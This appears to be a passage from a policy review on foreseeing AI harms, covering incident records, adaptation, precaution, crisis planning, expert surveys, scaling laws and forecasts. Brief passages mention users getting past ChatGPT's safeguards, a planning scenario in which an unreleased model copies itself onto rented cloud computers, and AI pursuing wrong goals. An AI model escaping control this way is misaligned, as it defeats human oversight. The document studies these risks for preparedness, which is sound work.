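| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns the system to a harmful purpose | Forum users made hateful recordings in celebrities' cloned voices |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker interferes with the system or defeats its safeguards | Users got past ChatGPT's safeguards soon after its release |
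| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results | Software in Arkansas miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should correct the system do not | Reviewers accepted a voice-recognition tool's findings of exam fraud |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Scheduling software gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

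AI failure was the most common pathway, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents in the sample. Some of the failures Hoffmann describes would have been easy to find. The Arkansas software made errors for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite their complaints, neither the agency nor the supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The voice-recognition tool was meant to catch people who sat English tests in place of visa applicants. It flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have raised suspicion. Reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas.

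These cases support the view that many AI harms are foreseeable, but Hoffmann did not count how many of the 200 were foreseeable. She writes that some incidents are unforeseeable, while others result from negligence or reckless disregard of obvious dangers. She would have needed developers' internal records to tell them apart, and those are generally not public.

Hoffmann also concludes that harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. She bases this on the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems, and did not calculate a correlation. Measuring the relationship would require knowing how many people used each system and for what, since a simple tool used to decide thousands of prison sentences has more opportunities to do harm than a powerful model in a laboratory. Her examples do show that simple systems can be dangerous, so laws that cover only the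 most powerful models will miss a lot of harm. Her examples are much weaker evidence about the danger from models more capable than any in the database.

Learning about future harms from past ones involves the same difficulty. Hoffmann's six pathways will probably fit many future incidents, since they fitted the random sample, which included newer incidents. But the categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. For example, if an AI system caused a war by mistake, that would count as an AI failure, but knowing this in advance would not help anyone prevent it.

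The record is also too short to rule out rare disasters. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. None of the 1,200 incidents killed a million people, so the upper limit for such disasters is about one in 400 incidents. The database gained 279 incidents in about the first nine months of 2025. Even at 279 a year, a rate of one in 400 would mean such a disaster about every 17 months. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, and the database relies on news reports, which over-represent dramatic events and miss slow harms such as overreliance on AI in schools.

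A small incident is most useful as a warning when it shares a cause with a larger one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse did little damage, but it gave the nuclear industry a chance to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies this idea to the law. Because no company could pay compensation for a catastrophe, the essay proposes that courts make developers pay more than ordinary damages when a small harm reveals the risk of a much larger one.

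### Adapting society to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect efforts to restrict dangerous models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build such models, governments will find it harder to supervise them all. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask how society can reduce the damage once a given ability is widely available.

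"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the route to harm into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the last three steps count as adaptation. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use less likely, *defence* makes that use less likely to cause harm, and *remedy* reduces the damage if harm occurs.

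One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails tailored to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend itself against the rest, it can train staff, install software that warns of suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by keeping false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot be sure which are genuine.

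None of these measures has to work every time. If each of three layers stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, and the layers fail independently, 8 attacks in 1,000 will get through all three. But the layers may not fail independently. For example, an attacker who has taken over a senior manager's account can learn staff names, send messages that raise no suspicion and approve access to files.

These measures work only against kinds of harm that someone has already identified. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can deal with them, and that some dangers may cause permanent damage even if they go unchecked only briefly. Their own comparison to smoking is discouraging, because society took decades to act after the dangers of smoking were widely understood.

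### Aviation, medicines and power stations

Older industries offer some evidence that people can make a dangerous technology safe without foreseeing every accident. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and simulated repeated flights by raising and lowering the cabin pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. The manufacturer had tested the cabin before the aircraft entered service but had greatly overestimated how many flights it could withstand. Later designs took account of the findings. Manufacturers and airlines learned from many such investigations over the following decades, and flying became far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77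 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Drug companies test a medicine on small groups of people before larger ones, but some side effects appear only after it goes on sale. Merck's painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for five years, and millions of people had taken it, when continued testing in a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

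After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute to share reports of mishaps, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would reach other plants. Such warnings help only if operators act on them. In 2008 the owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres at the site, but it had not raised the plant's defences when a huge tsunami struck in 2011.

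Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not power stations, whose accidents hurt people nearby and turned the public against them. Public pressure may be weaker for an AI product whose victims live all over the world.

AI differs from these industries in other ways that make learning harder. Investigators of the Comet had wreckage to examine, whereas Hoffmann could not tell in 48 of the 200 sampled incidents whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way airlines can ground a faulty aircraft. A medicine's formula usually stays the same for years, while a company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times a year, so last year's safety record is for a different product.

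Governments also forced much of the improvement in the older industries through licensing, compulsory reports and independent investigations. The comparison therefore supports regulating AI more than it supports waiting. Hoffmann wants compulsory incident reports for AI that include details of the system involved.

### When the first accident is too large

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that trial and error works only if society can recover from the errors. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The paper compares Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude with that of people who, in early 2020, thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for because the forecasts depended on unproven assumptions, which could be confirmed only after the virus had spread.

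Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals speculative, and argue that nobody can estimate its probability properly without similar past events or a precise model. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative. It adds that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none.

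That last point is right, but it does not determine what precautions to take. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and defences that would help whether or not the catastrophe is possible. They oppose drastic restrictions on AI because they think these would concentrate power and do serious damage if the danger turned out not to exist.

The AI Futures Project also disputes that AI spreads slowly. It argues that the boldest users, not cautious hospitals, set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. In an American Medical Association survey, doctors' use of AI included routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

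Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument where harm depends on people changing how they work. But a faulty update can reach millions of users within hours, even if they rely little on the product. In 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours before the company took it down.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that criminals do not need to wait for organisations to adapt. They base their case about misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, when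 teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

Even so, they think relying on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands would be riskier. Uranium enrichment gives governments a physical bottleneck to control, but AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If a cheaper training method suddenly made dangerous abilities common, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

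This answers the objection about speed better than the one about a first accident that is too large. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months' delay may be valuable if defenders use the time. Defences against a catastrophe also have to be in place before it happens, so governments must pay for them before an accident proves the need. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this "underwhelming". Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. They point out that the federal government had not taken concrete action even on transparency rules and outside audits, which both camps support.

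## The case for preparing without relying on prediction

People who disagree about how foreseeable AI harms are can still support the same policies, as they do with transparency rules and outside audits. Some researchers therefore look for policies that would make sense whoever is right. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments build technical expertise and the means to test and monitor AI systems, which would be useful whether progress is fast or slow. But some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and many of these preparations might come too late on that timetable.

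### Precaution or learning by use

Because AI's future development is so uncertain, Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, as well as particular uses such as credit scoring. A company might need a licence before developing a new system or putting AI to a new use. Officials would oversee each system's design, training objective, training run, testing and release. This general review would give them a chance to catch harms that legislators hadn't thought of and so hadn't written laws against.

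Arbel and colleagues give the example of a mistake at OpenAI. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward during a training run, so the model learned to write whatever human raters liked least. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an error as a major accident. But an automatic alarm could have caught it whether or not OpenAI had a licence, so the example is better evidence for monitoring training than for requiring government approval.

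Arbel and colleagues, like Tokson writing alone, favour "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They point out that later generations can speed AI up if today's rules prove too strict, but nobody can reverse extinction. However, caution also has a bad worst case. Arbel and colleagues accept that AI might one day help to stop an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic, and reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. In a footnote, they consider the objection that it might then be too late to develop the technology, and answer that this cannot justify having no regulation. That is a fair defence of some regulation, but it does not help a government decide how strict to be.

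Howell starts from the same uncertainty but doubts that advance approval can handle it. Engineers could make older, rule-based AI safer by making it more precise, but generative AI produces endlessly varied output, and people use it in institutions that are also hard to predict. Howell therefore prefers rules for each use, with insurance or other redress for the harm they fail to prevent.

Precaution and learning by use suit different harms. An insurer can compensate someone whom an AI system wrongly refused a loan, and the bank can correct the system. Compensation is no use after a catastrophe that kills the victims and bankrupts the insurer. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on whether people can undo the damage and whether they learn more by waiting or by using the product.

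### When a slower start is worth its cost

Suppose a country's 100 hospitals could adopt an AI system that would save each of them £1 million a year for ten years. There is a 20% chance that the system has a hidden flaw, which would come to light after a year of use and cause £20 million of irreversible damage to each hospital using the system. The country could install the system everywhere at once, or try it in ten hospitals for a year and extend it to the others only if no flaw appears.

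| | If the system is sound (80%) | If it is flawed (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 100 hospitals at once** | £1,000m gain | £1,900m loss | £420m gain |
| **Ten hospitals first** | £910m gain | £190m loss | £690m gain |

The slower start costs £90 million, because 90 hospitals go without the savings for a year. It removes a 20% chance of £1,800 million in damage, which is an expected loss of £360 million. The country does not need to know the exact chance. Waiting is worth the money whenever the chance is above 5%, because 5% of the £20 million in damage per hospital is the £1 million that each hospital gives up. A very rough estimate is therefore enough if it is clearly above or below 5%.

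Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss,

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a danger would reveal itself, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. So this year's gain has to exceed half a per cent of everything the industry would lose if a disaster left it stuck with the technology.

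Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. On these figures, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The more productive technology spreads more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that its potential damage grows with its power, and because faster growth makes a short delay matter less to the total value of future output. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

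The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less severe disasters. They write that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameter values.

They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if few industries use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, arguing that harms such as misinformation or disruption to schools are hard to assess until people use AI in earnest. If so, society learns very little during a pause. Where people can withdraw the technology or fix it later, faster adoption brings the benefits and the knowledge sooner. In the hospital example, if the damage were only £2 million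 per hospital and ended when the hospital switched the system off, the trial would cost £90 million to avoid an expected £36 million of damage.

A limited release is a compromise that lets some people use a product without exposing most others to it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study how a regulator should manage one. In their model, a larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes society to more harm. The developer bears little of that harm and is more optimistic than the regulator, so it releases the product too widely. Making developers pay for harm afterwards does not fully solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to owe little. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator first decide whether the product needs a limited trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They cite Project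 Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release in order to learn.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They propose a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does so because it may learn something by waiting, and society benefits from that caution too. The guarantee does not cover ignorance about the harm, since the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous and an estimate of how bad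 the damage would be.

The case for a slow start fails if the trial cannot reveal the problem. A flaw that appears only after five years, or in one patient in a million, would probably go unnoticed in a one-year trial at ten hospitals, so the trial would only delay the damage. The case is also weaker if a few users can do as much harm as many. One person with a dangerous enough tool could start a pandemic, so people would have to learn about that danger before any release. Approving a model and withdrawing it later does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. A country that holds back its own companies also gains less if foreign companies release similar products, because harms such as cyberattacks cross borders.

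### Preparing for many futures

Governments usually prepare for crises by ranking them by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed against COVID-19 because planners had not allowed for people without symptoms spreading the disease. The assessment behind the register also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, which rules out many of the AI harms that people fear most.

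Mengesha and colleagues ask instead which abilities a government would need in many different crises. They call these "capabilities", a term that elsewhere in AI policy usually refers to what a model can do. Their method has three steps.

1. Planners collect scenarios in four areas: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biology and cyberattacks. In each area they ask three either-or questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for scenarios to fit all eight combinations of answers. This keeps them from collecting variations on one fear. An American list of 15 national emergencies, by comparison, included 12 about terrorism.
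2. They list the things a government might have to do, such as shutting down a model that is already in use. For each scenario they ask whether the action would help, whether the government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.
3. The government chooses a rule for setting priorities. It might favour actions that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, or those that matter most in the worst scenarios.

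In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether the law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues themselves rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, rating each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on these before agreeing which disaster was most likely. Twelve of the 13 generally needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. These results illustrate the method but are far too limited to base a budget on.

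The method still involves some prediction. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, and they acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. A set of ten cyberattack scenarios and one coup scenario would produce a plan that favours computer security. Yet the plan may also help in crises that nobody imagined, if they need similar responses. For example, the power to shut down rented computers is useful whatever a model is doing on them.

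### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies when to act, which capability-based planning does not. It pairs a test result with the safeguard that must follow. For example, a company might promise that if a test shows that a model gives novices substantial help with making a biological weapon, the company will withhold the model until it has stronger security. Nobody has to forecast when a model will reach that point, because the company can repeat the test on each new model.

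Such a commitment still depends on several predictions. Someone has to name the dangerous ability beforehand, so the commitment cannot cover a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. The test has to detect the ability, despite the evaluation gap. The company also has to choose a safeguard strong enough for a model that does not exist yet.

The company also has to keep its promise. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to make any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. That is understandable for a company with competitors, but it means a dangerous test result may not be enough to trigger a slowdown. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to have the power to verify and enforce such commitments. They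 also want governments to decide which officials will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a threshold.

### Estimating what has never happened

Governments deciding how much to spend on these precautions need some estimate of the losses the spending might prevent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based on past losses cover only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes while insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating the exercise gradually brings more catastrophes into the calculation.

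They start from a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss up to time *t* is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events by that time, and each Z is the cost of one event. If underwriters expected a certain disaster once every 200 years on average, at an average cost of £40 billion, the expected loss would be £200 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues use American terrorism insurance as their precedent. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and gave them the street corner and wind direction. Insurers can attempt this because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But they were not asked to estimate how often such an attack would happen. That is harder, and the precedent does not show that underwriters could do it for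 AI harms.

The scenario writers and the underwriters are supposed to work independently. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing may come to think it likely, and a separate underwriter can judge it less likely. The method could correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency. It cannot show how many catastrophes no one has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it will not remove the deepest uncertainty.

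Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked AI specialists for estimates. This is the study in which experts gave 18 of 24 areas of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

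Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest average chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

The experts' average ratings of harm were mostly close to "substantial", the middle level, but the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, than about risks such as cybercrime. They had read one another's reasons, so they probably did not disagree just because they misunderstood the question.

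An average can hide such a split. If 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and 20 put it at 90%, the average is about 20%, a figure none of them gave. The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how precisely the average was measured, not how widely opinions ranged or how accurate the experts are.

The averages may also be too high. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer the survey, and the experts rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although one tournament counted only catastrophes with at least 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million.

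The experts could not agree on how likely a catastrophe was, but they agreed more about who should act. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Many of the ratings that assigned primary responsibility met Saeri and colleagues' standard for consensus, which required at least 90% of experts to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to choose the median itself.

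## Whether the abilities of new models can be forecast

Some AI harms require only abilities that models already have, such as writing a convincing letter for a fraudster. Others depend on abilities that models have only just gained or do not yet have, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. People can prepare for these harms only if they see the ability coming. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that abilities "often emerge faster than experts expect", and that safety measures fall behind as a result. Recent forecasts mostly support this claim. However, developers can predict one property of a new model, its training loss, very accurately before they train it.

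### Scaling laws

Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate" coming next. The researcher does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, and zero if it always gave the right token a probability of 100%.

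In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated the loss as

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

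where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will put next. A model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens would have a loss of about 2.58. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times the computing power and brings the loss down to 2.13. Another hundredfold increase brings it to 1.91. Each increase achieves less than the one before, but the developer knows roughly how much to expect.

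OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was very close, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Loss is an average over every kind of text, so a smooth fall in loss does not show when a particular skill will appear. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to the right answers rises from 10% to 90%, the model has learned to add, but its overall loss has fallen by only about 0.0002.

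### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of skills that small models lacked and larger ones had. They called these skills emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on simple arithmetic was close to zero in the smaller versions and jumped at 13 billion weights. Kolt's warning about algorithmic black swans relies on such jumps.

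Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough score.

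For example, suppose a job has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model is equally accurate at each step. If mistakes are independent, the model's chance of finishing the job is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy at each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of completing all ten steps** | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

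Raising accuracy at each step from 50% to 70% hardly changes how often a model completes the whole job, while raising it from 80% to 95% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Someone who tested only the whole job would have little warning, because at 60% accuracy per step, 100 attempts would more likely than not produce no successes. Measuring each step would give evaluators a way to anticipate the improvement.

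Schaeffer and colleagues showed that better measurement can make some abilities more predictable, but not that sudden jumps in all-or-nothing scores are harmless. Many kinds of harm require every step to succeed, just as a burglar must get through every lock to steal anything, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for them.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring method changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that, even with partial credit, models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold.

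### Predicting particular tasks

Developers have had some success at predicting particular skills. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were good for most problems, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, which small models solved too rarely to show a trend. The hardest problems are also the most likely to involve a new ability.

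In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues trained a series of small models with 1% of the compute used for the large ones. They used the small models to predict the large models' loss on each task, then converted that loss into accuracy. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two percentage points of the large models' actual accuracy. A broader review by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases examined, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

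In November 2026, OpenAI published much more of its own data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the losses of the company's models and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's test data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability of the right next token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

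*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how, over that range, models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to solving open mathematical problems. Nobody could have predicted that sequence from the percentages. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. A bank or a hospital could act on that forecast only if it specified which abilities to prepare for.

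### When the training method changes

Loss also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

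Better tools can have a similar effect. In the ten-step job, suppose a model with 80% accuracy gets software that reliably detects each mistake and allows one more attempt. Accuracy at each step rises to 96%, and the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 66%, with no change to the model. This is a problem for if-then commitments that use loss as the trigger. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

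Even the trend in loss can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

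At least three explanations for the sudden fall lead to different forecasts for 2027. AI may be helping OpenAI find better training methods, in which case the fast pace could continue. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was probably catching up. On this account, the company had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would make the fall partly a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a flaw in the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

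General measures of capability show no matching acceleration in early 2026, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so test scores and loss can improve at different times. Techkoll also reports that METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

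The capability measures also departed from their trend, two years earlier. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of notes, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and found that OpenAI sped up in 2024 but Anthropic only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. If both companies sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, forecasters could have used OpenAI's experience to anticipate Anthropic's, but they had no such precedent for OpenAI.

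### The forecasting record

Forecasters have done fairly well when they extended an existing trend by a few months. METR measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a human one hour. METR originally predicted that time horizons would double every seven months. Four leading models of 2025 reached the predicted time horizons one to three months early, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*.

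The time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a seven-month doubling time, that would shift the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about eight months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

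Forecasts over longer periods have missed by more. The writer Benjamin Todd joined a panel of forecasters in August 2025. His article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his and other people's predictions with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) does the same for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. The table shows some of the results.

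| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
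| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A survey of forecasters: 88% on the same test by the end of 2025 | 81% |

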